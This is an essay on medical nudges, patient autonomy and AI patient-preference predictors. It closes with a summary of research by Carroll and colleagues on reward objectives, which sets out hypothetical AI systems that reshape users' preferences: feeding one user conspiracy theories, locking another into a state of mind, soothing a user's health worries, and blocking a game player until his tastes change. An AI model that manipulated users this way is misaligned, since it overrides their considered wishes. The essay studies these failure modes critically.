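The test rules out indifference, but a patient who has a strong preference and has not yet worked out what it is would also be unmoved by a shorter stay. Raskoff replies that the difficulty sometimes remains after someone has gathered all the relevant information and deliberated carefully. That is believable for some patients. A doctor with 20 minutes for the appointment can hardly tell which kind of patient she is talking to, but both kinds need time to think.

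Raskoff argues that when a choice is hard, choosing for oneself takes two steps. The person first settles how much each of her values counts, which gives her a preference, and then chooses the option she prefers. Raskoff calls the autonomy involved in the first step *formative autonomy* and contrasts it with *decisional autonomy*, which is choosing what one most prefers from an adequate range of options. Defenders of nudges usually have decisional autonomy in mind. A nudge preserves decisional autonomy if it removes no options and leads nobody to a less preferred one, but it may still get a patient to choose before she has settled what she values more.

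Raskoff imagines Alex, who is torn between oatmeal and pancakes at a restaurant that lists only healthy dishes on its main menu and the rest on a second menu, available on request. If Alex orders oatmeal without settling how much she cares about taste, she loses little. Raskoff, however, is concerned with "momentous" choices, which are both hard and likely to affect what sort of life a person leads. Her examples include whether to continue chemotherapy that is unlikely to work, whether to donate a kidney, and whether to get a cochlear implant late in life.

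Her argument undercuts the common defense that nudges are harmless because they work only on people without strong preferences. Scott Halpern and colleagues tested how defaults affect seriously ill patients completing advance directives, which record the care a person wants if she can no longer decide. Patients were significantly more likely to choose comfort care when the form made it the default than when the form had no default, and the same was true of life-extending care. The researchers then told the patients about the manipulation, and none changed their choices.

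In a follow-up paper, Gorin and colleagues conclude that patients tend to endorse such choices on reflection, and that doctors may nudge patients who lack settled preferences toward what is in their best interest. Raskoff argues instead that if these patients had no settled view about how to die, this was exactly the kind of decision they should make for themselves. She seems right that the results do not show the nudge to be harmless. The results do not clearly show endorsement either, since dying patients may have reasons not to reopen the subject that are unrelated to whether the choice on the form was right for them.

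### Drifting into a legal career

In *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences*, a blog post about her article, Raskoff uses Chang's example of choosing between becoming a lawyer and a philosopher to show what people lose when someone else settles their preferences. Suppose a student is drawn to both careers, has no overall preference, and would not be swayed by a slightly higher salary in either. Someone nudges her toward law, and she does what Chang calls drifting: she becomes a lawyer because it is the easiest path, without ever deciding that she cares more about what law offers.

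The article describes how such a nudge could work, with medicine in place of law. A student's academic adviser registers her for premedical courses before they meet and gives her pamphlets about the entrance exam. When she says she is also considering philosophy, he tells her that she is free to cancel her registration and give up a career in medicine. Everything he says is true, and she can still choose philosophy. But he has made medicine the default and framed philosophy as a loss, when he could just as easily have done the reverse.

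The student who drifts into law may never settle her preference, and feel alienated years later from a career she simply found herself in. Or she may adapt, coming to prefer law because she is now a lawyer. Adapting would count as a success under Sunstein's test. Raskoff thinks it arguably reduces her autonomy more than alienation does, because whoever nudged her has settled her preference as well as her career. Christman's test of alienation, which Engelen and Nys use, would detect the problem if she is alienated but perhaps not if she has adapted.

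Raskoff's ranking of the two outcomes is debatable. The alienated lawyer has a reason to reconsider, which the contented one may never have. But people often learn what they value from experience. A lawyer who discovers in her third year that she loves arguing for clients has found a reason she could not have fully appreciated as a student. If she then thinks about philosophy again and decides to stay, she has settled her preference for herself, though late. She differs from someone who likes being a lawyer only because she is used to it, though both might give the same answer in a satisfaction survey. A patient may have no second chance to decide, because he cannot undo an operation.

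It is also hard to say how anyone settles an incomplete preference rationally. Raskoff left this open in the blog post, and her later article compares three proposals:

- Chang thinks a person can create a reason by committing herself to some feature of an option, such as the chance of living to see her grandchildren.
- On a view suggested by the philosopher David Schmidtz's work, she asks which preference would better serve a broader aim, such as having something to live for.
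- On the philosopher Laura Ekstrom's view, she should adopt the preference that best fits the long-standing, mutually supporting preferences that make up her "true self".

Raskoff finds it hard to see what a patient would need time to think about if Chang is right that no commitment is better grounded than another. She suggests combining the views, so that a person first looks for guidance in her aims and other preferences, and simply commits herself if these don't settle the choice.

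The combined view has the awkward consequence that, to the extent a patient's broader aims favor one answer, she had an ideal preference after all, and a doctor who knew her well could have steered her to it. Raskoff would still object to the steering. She argues that when a choice is momentous, it matters that a person deliberates for herself, even if someone else could reliably tell her what she would conclude. Enoch makes the same complaint about the kosher diner, but the patient is still working out her commitments.

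### Preference architecture

A government or a hospital system can influence what a whole population comes to want, whereas a surgeon influences one patient at a time. Johannes Kniess calls this population-wide influence "preference architecture" in *Libertarian paternalism and the problem of preference architecture*. He argues that if a law made cafeterias hide burgers permanently, the tastes of people who never saw any other kind of cafeteria would probably change, though he grants that hiding burgers for one day would not end anyone's passion for them. Defaults can also change tastes when people try the default option and like it, or when they take it as a sign of what others approve of.

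Kniess thinks this creates a dilemma for Thaler and Sunstein. They defend nudging partly by arguing that no arrangement of choices is neutral. But governments cannot avoid influencing preferences either. If unavoidable influence justifies steering people's choices, it should also justify steering their preferences, and then a government can no longer judge what is good for people by preferences that it is shaping. If it justifies neither, Thaler and Sunstein lose one of their best arguments.

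Sunstein discusses a mild case in which fuel economy labels may lead car buyers to care more about fuel economy. He replies that "we really should not be too fussy or clever here". Kniess answers that the preferences at issue are not always trivial. Over a lifetime, laws on work, marriage and education shape people's deepest aims, even if no single question on a form does.

His own solution uses John Rawls's idea of primary goods, such as health and wealth, which are useful to people whatever else they want. Kniess thinks that where preferences are malleable, a government should arrange things so that people end up with more of these goods. Where preferences are robust, the government may help people satisfy them, provided that the preferences are compatible with fair institutions and that doing so doesn't lead people to want things that would leave them with fewer primary goods. When primary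 goods conflict, citizens should decide through democratic deliberation which take priority.

This is a reasonable way to decide whether to encourage saving for old age. It is less helpful for the patient with throat cancer, because the operation offers him a better chance of years without cancer but brings months of discomfort, so health counts on both sides. Citizens could decide together what surgeons must tell every patient, but not how much this patient should mind a feeding tube. Kniess's argument does show, however, that a hospital's standard wording deserves more scrutiny than one surgeon's. If every leaflet and consent form describes surgery as the chance to beat cancer, patients may arrive already thinking of refusal as giving up, and the hospital will have partly shaped what looks like their initial preference.

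### When a framed patient reasons well

So far the standard has seemed unable to guide the doctor. It can also imply, for no good reason, that she did wrong. Suppose the patient with throat cancer is at first inclined to refuse the operation, hears that four out of five patients are free of cancer five years later, thinks about it overnight and consents. The doctor's framing fails to protect the patient's initial preference, just as the warnings that changed Jonathan's mind about phoning while driving failed to protect his, but the patient may have reasoned well.

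Parmer judges this case, like other nudges, by whether the patient followed good rules and could have dropped them. Believing an expert is usually a good rule, but someone who hears a doctor on television deny that smoking causes lung cancer, and suspects that a tobacco company pays the doctor, should stop following it. So Thomas may be reasoning well when he takes his doctor's advice, as long as he would reconsider if he learned that she earned more by operating.

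Parmer requires a responsible nudge to meet both conditions, and adds that the rule should draw on people's own view of what counts as a reason. Parmer knew of no study that had directly tested whether people's contrary reasons stop a nudge from working.

The requirement about people's own view of their reasons is the hardest for framing to meet. Parmer discusses voters who pick the first candidate on the ballot. He says that even if the order happened to match the candidates' quality, this would not be a good rule for voters who see no reason in it. A patient might accept that his surgeon's optimistic wording shows she recommends the operation, and count that as a reason to have it. But he would probably not accept that "four out of five recover" is a better reason than "one in five does not". If the wording sways him only because it sounds better, his view of his reasons plays no part in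 its effect.

Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, goes further than Parmer. He rejects the assumption, common to critics and defenders, that nudges bypass reasoning. He argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms that exist to respond to them, and that refusing to nudge can threaten people's autonomy by withholding good reasons from them. On this account, a surgeon who stresses the survival figure to a patient preoccupied with the tube draws the patient's attention to something he was neglecting.

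Parmer is sympathetic to Levy's view but thinks Levy has not shown enough. An advertisement can make it salient that attractive people smoke, but that is no reason to buy cigarettes. Levy says that the mechanism misfires in such cases, and Parmer replies that we would need to know much more about these mechanisms to tell when they misfire.

Levy claims that nudges dispose us to respond to considerations according to their actual strength as reasons. That makes sense for beliefs, because the evidence supports a survival rate to some definite degree. But if Thomas has not settled how much a longer life matters to him compared with the risk of the operation, there may be no fact about how strong a reason the survival rate gives him. Emphasizing the survival rate then cannot correct his weighing, because he has not yet weighed the two.

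Levy's more limited claim about "nudges to reason" avoids this problem. *Nudges in a post-truth world* defends nudges that change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence, for example by choosing a messenger whom the audience will not dismiss. A hospital might ask a former patient to describe life with a feeding tube to someone who distrusts surgeons. Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that such nudges respect autonomy. In *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) replied that Keeling had shown at most that they may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways and circumstances. That seems fair, since the hospital could also choose a former patient because he was very happy with his tube.

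Parmer illustrates his own worry about this kind of influence with a grocer who puts high-margin snacks at the entrance and better snacks, at about the same price, near the cash registers. Shoppers follow the often sensible rule of taking the first snack that looks good enough, and they would drop the rule if they saw a reason to. They see none, so they reason well and still go home with the worse snack. The grocer's plan depends on their reasoning, so he has not undermined it. The plan works even better on shoppers who sincerely want what they pick up, since they have no interest in stopping themselves. Parmer concludes that the grocer leaves shoppers' ability to guide themselves intact and uses it to undermine their autonomy in some other respect.

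A hospital that earns more from surgery could manipulate its patients with accurate statistics by choosing which ones to show them. The patients might think carefully about every figure they were given and reach a conclusion that follows from those figures. Their deliberation would be a large part of why they reached it, but the hospital would still have manipulated them. Anyone who cares about deliberation therefore also has to ask who selected the information, and why.

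### Correcting a belief and replacing a weight

Parmer's surgeon suspects that her patient will give the tube "too much weight". He may wrongly believe that the tube is permanent, which she can correct without changing his values. Or he may know how long he will need it and dread it more than she would. In that case she has no error to correct, and if she picks the more attractive figure to offset his dread, she replaces his weighting with hers.

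The surgeon can avoid this by telling him both that four patients in five are free of cancer after five years and that one in five still has it. Giving both figures takes a few seconds longer than giving one, and it lets him see that they describe the same odds. She still has to say one of them first, but he no longer depends on her choice of which one to tell him.

An open recommendation can also let the patient weigh the options himself. If the surgeon says that she would put up with months on a feeding tube for a good chance of five years without cancer, the patient learns what trade-off she would make and can answer that he would not make it. Thomas's doctor also gives advice, but supports it by dwelling on the losses on one side. Thomas learns her conclusion but not how she reached it, so he cannot disagree with her reasoning. A doctor who books the operation first and then mentions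 that the patient may cancel is acting like the student's adviser, even if she does it politely.

The time a patient has to decide matters as much as the doctor's wording. Raskoff describes a Texas law that took effect in September 2021 and banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. Providers reported that some patients learned they were pregnant and had to decide what to do at the same appointment. Those patients still had a choice, but Raskoff argues that many of them could not make it for themselves because they had no time to work out what they wanted. A surgeon can also deny a patient that time, on a smaller scale, by asking for a signature at the end of the first consultation when there is no medical reason to hurry.

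Some nudges prompt people to weigh their options. A clinic could ask patients to write down what they most hope for and most fear before they hear any statistics. Raskoff cites a trial in which Christopher Manz and colleagues nudged doctors to have serious conversations with cancer patients about their illness. She also warns doctors not to mistake the hesitation that such conversations may produce for an inability to decide. A widely used account of decision-making capacity requires a patient to communicate a clear choice, so a patient who is still deciding may appear to lack capacity.

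Some patients would rather not weigh the options themselves. Raskoff allows that this can be reasonable, and says doctors should promote patients' opportunity to settle their preferences, whether or not they take it. A patient who has heard both figures and understands what the surgeon would be trading off has had that opportunity, even if he asks the surgeon to decide. Thomas has not had it in the case Sunstein describes.

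## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe a patient who, unlike Thomas, cannot answer her doctor. S, a married woman of 26, has a cardiac arrest at home. Doctors resuscitate her, but her brain has gone too long without oxygen, and six months later they diagnose a persistent vegetative state. She depends on tube feeding and left no advance directive. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

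The person who decides for S is her surrogate, usually a close relative. In many countries he must use substituted judgment, which means deciding as she would have decided, even if he prefers another option or thinks another would be better for her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question (what S would have chosen if she were able) and a moral claim (that her surrogate ought to choose the same).

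### How accurately relatives predict

An unconscious patient can't confirm whether her surrogate predicted her wishes correctly, so researchers test surrogates on people who can still answer. They describe an illness, ask the patient which treatments she would want, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answers. The usually cited figure is that surrogates are right 68 percent of the time, which comes from a 2006 systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that the review covered 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios, more than 90 percent of which were about treatment needed to save or sustain life.

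In the studies that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* compares, median accuracy is 71 percent, and the middle half of the results lie between 64 and 75 percent. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) treats an average as a ceiling when it states that accuracy rarely exceeds 68 percent.

Letting patients choose their own surrogate does not seem to make predictions more accurate. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, the review that found 68 percent accuracy also found that surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and that earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference. But a 1994 study in the dementia comparison linked such conversations to a 29 percent improvement. *I Wish I Knew* reports that the conversations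 mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know, which is worrying if the surrogates' predictions are no better.

Even a high accuracy score can mean little when almost all patients would make the same choice. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes a test in which 200 patients and their surrogates imagined that the patient had had a stroke. Surrogates were right 96 percent of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered yes would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

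Some surrogates may not be trying to predict what the patient would choose. One study found that 78 percent of them thought more about the patient's well-being than about her preferences. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) reports that surrogates' own values also seem to affect what they recommend for patients with dementia. If S's parents say that she would want to live, it may be because they want her to.

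Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care. A relative who remembers exactly what S said two years ago could still be wrong about what she would say now.

### From averages to a patient's own writing

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor (PPP), a statistical model that would supplement relatives' guesses. Researchers would ask a large, representative sample of the public which treatments they would want in various situations, and record traits such as age, gender and insurance status. The model would use the relationship between traits and answers to estimate what a patient who had never taken the survey would want. For S, the prediction might be that most young women of her background would not want tube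 feeding.

Critics objected that such an estimate uses the wrong kind of evidence even if it is accurate, because S's age and insurance are not her reasons for wanting anything. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, responded by proposing the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. Its makers would fine-tune a large language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts, such as S's emails, blog posts, social media posts and health records. They could give the more relevant texts more weight by repeating them more often in training.

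Her family or doctors could then ask the model about the decision they face. It would estimate which treatment S would prefer, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strongly she would feel about each. It might predict that S, unlike most women of her age, would want the feeding to continue.

*Proposing a Better AI‐Powered Solution to Predict Patients' Preferences* argues that a P4 is either unnecessary or unhelpful. If S's emails contain relevant evidence, her family can read them, and they provide more context than a model's answer. An example in Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, rather supports this. They imagine a P4 that justifies its prediction about a patient named John by citing an email he wrote in 1990, after a stroke left a friend's father unable to communicate. John wrote that he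 would never want to be kept alive like that. Anyone who has this email hardly needs the prediction, but somebody first has to find it among decades of messages, and that may be the most useful thing a P4 could do.

### What tests had found by 2026

As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not yet completed and formally tested a P4. The closest thing to one is in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), in which Starke, Schopp and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, another on information that a health record is likely to contain, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6 percent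 accuracy.

The comparison with partners is the most persuasive part of this result, because the models and the partners predicted the same people's answers. The 70.6 percent score is harder to compare with the 68 percent from the 2006 review, because those studies involved different people and different treatments. The score also depends on how many participants gave the same answer, as with the clot-dissolving drug.

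Language models have predicted people's answers well on lower-stakes questions. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. On a general survey of social attitudes, the simulations matched people's answers about 85 percent as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that a model built from an interview about medical values might predict a patient's choices much better than most relatives do.

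That may be so, but we cannot directly compare this 85 percent with the 68 percent for relatives. If participants had repeated 80 percent of their own answers, for example, the simulations would have matched only 68 percent of their answers. The participants also sat for a long interview, whereas S may have left only emails. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* adds that in earlier work GPT-4, now an old model, predicted *average* patient choices about 70 percent of the time, which left open whether language models can predict how one patient's choices differ from another's.

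### Satisfying a preference, matching a choice and choosing

Suppose a P4 correctly predicts that S would want the feeding to continue, and her family agrees to continue it. On the success-based idea of autonomy, this serves S's autonomy well, because she gets what she would have wanted. On the deliberation-based idea it does not, because she has not weighed the options. S has no part in the decision, whereas the kosher diner's part in choosing his lunch is debatable.

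Benzinger and colleagues, who surveyed German anesthesiologists and internists, draw a similar contrast in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*. Doctors may find a predictor useful if they think autonomy requires treatment to fit the patient's preferences, but futile if they think it requires her to understand her options, weigh them and reach a decision, since a predictor helps her do none of this. Benzinger and colleagues point out that anyone who calls predictors futile for this reason should say the same about decisions by relatives.

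Satisfying a patient's preference can mean choosing something she would not have chosen. Suppose a patient wants to recover but is so afraid of needles that she would have refused intravenous drugs. If doctors give her the drugs while she is unconscious, they satisfy her deeper preference but go against the choice she would have made. Earp and colleagues, replying to their critic Schwan, say that a P4 should aim at the deeper preference. It would then predict an ideal preference, and following its prediction would serve what Enoch calls non-alienation. This aim is sensible for someone with a phobia, but whoever builds the P4 then has to decide which refusals come from fear and which from conviction, much as Mary's friends would have to decide whether her diet or the mousse expressed the real Mary.

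The aim also makes a P4 harder to test, because accuracy studies score predictions against what people say they would choose. If a patient's answer reflected her fear of needles and the P4's prediction correctly excluded that fear, the study would count the prediction as an error.

A surrogate who satisfies S's deeper preference and chooses exactly as she would have has still not given her a choice. An advance directive comes closest to giving her one, because she would have written it herself while she was able to think about it. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* argues that predictions, no matter how personal the data behind them, differ in kind from preferences that a patient has deliberately formed and authorized others to use.

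Enoch's question about what explains a choice suggests that there are also differences of degree. If S had thought about life support and told a friend her conclusion, a good explanation of why doctors are feeding her would include that conclusion. If a P4 inferred her wishes from posts about her family and her faith, the explanation would include her values but no decision she had made. With a PPP, the explanation would include mostly other women's survey answers.

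S may also never have decided how much survival without awareness would matter to her. In that case her choice would be hard in Raskoff's sense, and there might be no answer for a P4 to predict. Earp and colleagues want a P4 to report how uncertain its predictions are, partly because patients can be uncertain themselves. But a report of even odds could mean either that the P4 had little evidence about S or that S was torn, and her family would need to know which.

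### Annoni's objection and the reply

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, rejects two assumptions he finds in the debate about P4s. One is that a P4 can help surrogates respect the autonomy of a patient who can no longer decide. The other is that respecting autonomy means satisfying a patient's treatment preferences. His main example is a doctor who gives a competent patient a placebo without telling him, reasonably assuming he would prefer it. The placebo has the effect the patient wants, but the doctor has not respected his autonomy. Annoni argues that if acting on S's presumed values respected her autonomy, acting on this patient's presumed values would also respect his, and doctors could then justify deceiving him.

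Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that they assume neither of these things. They agree that autonomy is more than satisfied preferences, and know of nobody who seriously argues otherwise. Their 2024 article described a standard on which a surrogate respects autonomy if she can "get the right answer", but immediately followed it with criticisms. They also write of S's *former* autonomy, and never claimed that she is autonomous now. They think that a surrogate who follows the values S held when competent can show respect for her as someone who once made her own decisions.

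Earp and colleagues think the placebo example fails because a doctor can ask a competent patient. The patient's current choice has priority, and deception undermines it however well the treatment fits his values. When the patient cannot be asked, surrogates should look first to an advance directive and then to his more general values. Earp and colleagues add that much of ordinary medicine would be wrong by Annoni's standard. Doctors treat unconscious people in emergencies, for example, and researchers use stored tissue for studies its donors never heard of.

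The reply to the placebo example is convincing, since the deception wrongs the patient by taking away a decision they could have made. Earp and colleagues are also right that they do not equate autonomy with satisfied preferences. But beyond accuracy, they ask only that a prediction draw on the patient's own words and conduct. This does not give S any part in the decision, and they do not say it does. The remaining disagreement is about whether serving the values she used to hold counts as respecting her autonomy or as something else worth doing.

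In *Ethical consideration of the limitation of substitute judgement and AI preference predictors*, Huang and Cong (2025) use a distinction from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. Deciding for oneself is useful because people usually know their own interests best, but it also has value as an activity. A good prediction could give S much of what people gain from knowing their own interests, but neither a P4 nor a relative can give her the activity of deciding.

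In a blog post about his article, *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, Annoni defends building P4s as a way to honour a patient's unique identity and to relieve surrogates of some of their burden. Both sides therefore have a reason to consult a good prediction, so their disagreement may change very little for S, though it matters more when the patient is awake.

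### Patients who can still decide

*What you believe you want, may not be what the algorithm knows* (2023) asks whether predictors might one day lead doctors to overrule the considered preferences of competent patients, but does not recommend it. Suppose the patient with throat cancer refuses the operation, and a P4 trained on years of his messages predicts that he would accept it. Earp and colleagues would follow his refusal. This seems right, partly because he wrote most of those messages before he had cancer and may have learned something since.

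Success-based autonomy cannot fully explain why a patient's refusal should count. If the P4 could identify his deep commitments better than he can while frightened, then on that view overruling him would make him more autonomous. His refusal should still count only if it matters that he makes the choice himself, as well as what he gets. It is less clear what Earp and colleagues would say about a patient who refuses a drip because she is afraid of needles and loses consciousness an hour later. Her refusal is a recent decision by a competent person, but it also comes from the kind of fear they want a P4 to discount.

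A prediction can inform a patient's choice without replacing it, and personal AI advisers can use predictions this way for people in good health too. The surgeon could tell the man with throat cancer that his old messages suggest he would put up with a lot to see his grandchildren grow up, and ask whether that is still true. He might say that it is and change his mind, or explain why it is no longer enough reason to consent. If she told him only that a model expected him to consent, he would have no reasons to weigh and might treat the prediction as final.

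Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest that a P4 could fill in an advance directive for a competent person to approve or edit. Earp and colleagues welcome the idea, which would let people correct the model while they still can and might lead more of them to complete a directive. But a pre-filled form is a default, like the ones that swayed seriously ill patients in Halpern's trial. Someone who signs it may accept the model's prediction only because it is already there, and her signature would look like evidence that the prediction was accurate. It would be safer to have her answer first and then show her where the model's predictions differed.

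In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) gave people a more active role by asking 15 participants, across four workshops, to train a prototype AI agent as their personal proxy in planning future care. To train a proxy, a person has to put into words what she cares about, which could prompt deliberation she would otherwise put off. The study can suggest how to design such a tool, but it is too small to show whether people who use one make better decisions.

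Some people would rather not think about these questions, and others care more about who decides than about the treatment. Earp and colleagues report that 21.8 percent of patients still give priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often don't know what a patient wants. If a hospital followed a P4 over the family's objections, it could choose the treatment such a patient wanted and still go against her wish to involve her family. Earp and colleagues therefore want people to say in advance whether they want a P4, which data it may use, and how much weight it should have against their relatives' views. A person who does this exercises what Sunstein calls second-order agency. She has not decided about tube feeding, but whatever treatment she gets will result partly from her own decision. S left no such instructions, so her husband and parents would have to decide whether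 to consult a P4.

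## AI systems that can change the preferences they serve

An AI assistant that talks to someone every day can change what that person wants, whereas a P4 could not change what S wanted because S was unconscious. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order her fast food. In a second version, the assistant's developers have trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is sincerely satisfied, though the Alice who gave the original instruction would have been horrified.

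Micah Carroll, a computer scientist, led this work, which is unrelated to the Carroll study of retirement plans. The paper is about which preferences an AI system is trained to serve, a choice developers make whether or not they notice it. A cafeteria director can be vague about whether she is serving her customers' initial or ideal preferences, but someone who trains an AI system by scoring its behavior has to use a particular person's scores from a particular time.

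### A model in which preferences can change

In reinforcement learning, an AI system tries out actions, receives a score for each, and gradually settles on a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high total. The rule that assigns the scores is the reward function, which here stands for the user's preferences. The usual mathematical framework, the Markov decision process, has one reward function that never changes. Carroll and colleagues replace it with what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

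- the situations that the user and the system can be in;
- the user's possible cognitive states, each written θ, which include anything in her mind that affects how she evaluates things, such as her values, beliefs and moods;
- the actions open to the AI system;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action;
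- a reward function for each cognitive state, which gives the score that a user in that state would assign to any step.

A user in one cognitive state can also score steps that happen while she is in another. For instance, while sober she can have firm views about what a friend should do for her when she is drunk. Below, *R*(*t*; θ) is the score the user would give in state θ to what happens at step *t*. Her actual state at that step is θₜ, her state at the start is θ₀, and the horizon *n* is the number of steps over which the system adds up scores.

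Sometimes one policy is best as judged from every state the user could be in, and the developer can adopt it. Carroll and colleagues call all other cases normatively ambiguous. In these cases the developer must decide which states' scores to add up, because the model has no rule for making that choice.

### Real-time reward and the conspiracy theorist

One natural choice is to score each step as the user feels about it at the time:

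Real-time reward = Σₜ *R*(*t*; θₜ)

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks or viewing time come close to serving people's current preferences, because people click on what they want at that moment. But a system can also increase these numbers by changing what people want.

Bob's feed can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing keeps him in his original state or returns him to it. In his original state, he rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, these ratings are +100 and −100. The first conspiracy theory therefore scores −100, because the original Bob rates it, and each later one scores +100, because the converted Bob does. Over *n* steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time totals −100 + 100(*n* − 1), and leaving him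 alone totals 10*n*.

| Horizon | Always show conspiracies | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

Once the horizon exceeds two steps, the best policy under real-time reward is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

This does not depend much on the particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change. If the user's long-run average score would be higher after the change than it could be without it, then real-time reward favors causing the change over a long enough horizon, because her initial objection, however strong, counts only once.

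A defender of real-time reward might say that the example gives Bob the wrong scores. If he really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would score the first step at −1,000 or −10,000, depending on how many years were at stake. Carroll and colleagues answer that this lets the original Bob set his scores strategically to outvote his later self. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two could go on like this indefinitely. The defender could also say that the converted Bob is happier, and that happiness is what matters. This assumes that the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale, and even if they are, the result can be hard to accept. In another of the paper's examples, a user scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her original state, and at 25 and 20 once the system has influenced her. She prefers inaction in both states. Real-time reward still favors influencing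 her at every step but the last, because she scores everything higher afterward.

### Initial reward, the unhappy poet and lock-in

A developer who wants to protect Bob could use his original scores throughout, whatever happens to him later:

Initial reward = Σₜ *R*(*t*; θ₀)

This is the initial-preference version of the preference-protection standard, written as a formula. It gives the right result for Bob, since his original self never wants to see conspiracies. It also seems to remove the incentive to manipulate, because a system gains nothing by changing scores it will not use.

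Carroll and colleagues show that this second advantage is an illusion, with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it will not make him happy. He is not pursuing poetry, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would hate being a poet once he became one. Derek initially scores a poet's life higher, so a system that maximizes initial reward pushes him into it. This changes his preferences, even though the system is optimizing for the old ones and gets no reward for creating new ones. The system then keeps encouraging him, and he scores his life at −10 at every step. After a hundred steps his own total is −1,000, and one can construct cases in which the total is arbitrarily low.

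If Derek knew that poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway, the assistant would have a good reason to help him start, but a poor reason to ignore him once he has tried it and wants to stop. An assistant following the real-time objective would leave Derek alone, although the same objective leads to a bad outcome for Bob.

Initial reward also depends heavily on when the developer takes the measurement. If she first learns Bob's scores when he is already a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep feeding him conspiracies. If he recovered by chance, the best policy would be to convert him again, against his current wishes, because the system would still be using the scores measured at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They adapt the term from writers who worry that advanced AI could fix the values of a whole society, and apply it to one person whom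 a system keeps unnaturally in one state of mind. Measuring Bob's preferences again every few months would not necessarily help, since while locked in he would say that he wants more of the same. The result shows what a perfect maximizer of initial reward would do. Whether current assistants have this effect is an empirical question.

Lock-in can be undramatic. Charlie uses a therapy chatbot whose developers trained it on what he approved of when he signed up. If he approved of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. In a cooperative cooking game, a robot helps a player who at first cares only about the score and about delivering plates of soup. Players in this version of the game come to enjoy whatever they do, so a player who carries one onion to the pot will start to like carrying onions. A robot that maximizes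 his initial reward therefore has a reason to keep him from carrying onions, even when the onion would raise the team's score. A robot that maximizes his real-time reward has a reason to make him like onions, because each plate of soup takes three onions and so gives him more to enjoy. It can do this by blocking him from delivering plates until he gives up and learns to like onions.

### Privileged reward and ideal preferences

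The developer can instead pick one cognitive state as the authoritative one, whether or not the user is ever in it:

Privileged reward = Σₜ *R*(*t*; θₚ)

If θₚ is the state of a fully informed and clear-headed user, the formula expresses the ideal-preference version of the standard. Carroll and colleagues connect this version with ideal observer theory in ethics and with a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They don't object to the formula, provided someone has found the right θₚ.

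They see two ways to look for it, and doubt both. One is to put the user in a state in which she gives perfect answers. But the philosopher Roderick Firth, who developed ideal observer theory, thought an ideal observer would have to be omniscient, and nobody can make a user omniscient. The other is to correct her ordinary answers for bias, which is the preference purification that Infante and colleagues criticized in economics. Machine learning has a similar problem. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report a proof that behavior alone cannot distinguish a person who pursues what she wants imperfectly from one who is perversely trying to avoid it. Even a rule that favors the simpler explanation cannot tell them apart. A developer has to make assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and those assumptions largely determine what the user is taken to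 "really" want.

Even a correct θₚ would not prevent every unwelcome change. If the developer privileges Derek's ambitious state, the system makes him a poet and he loses the ambition, just as he does when the system optimizes his initial reward.

### Five other objectives

The paper compares eight objectives in all. The remaining five are attempts to avoid the failures above.

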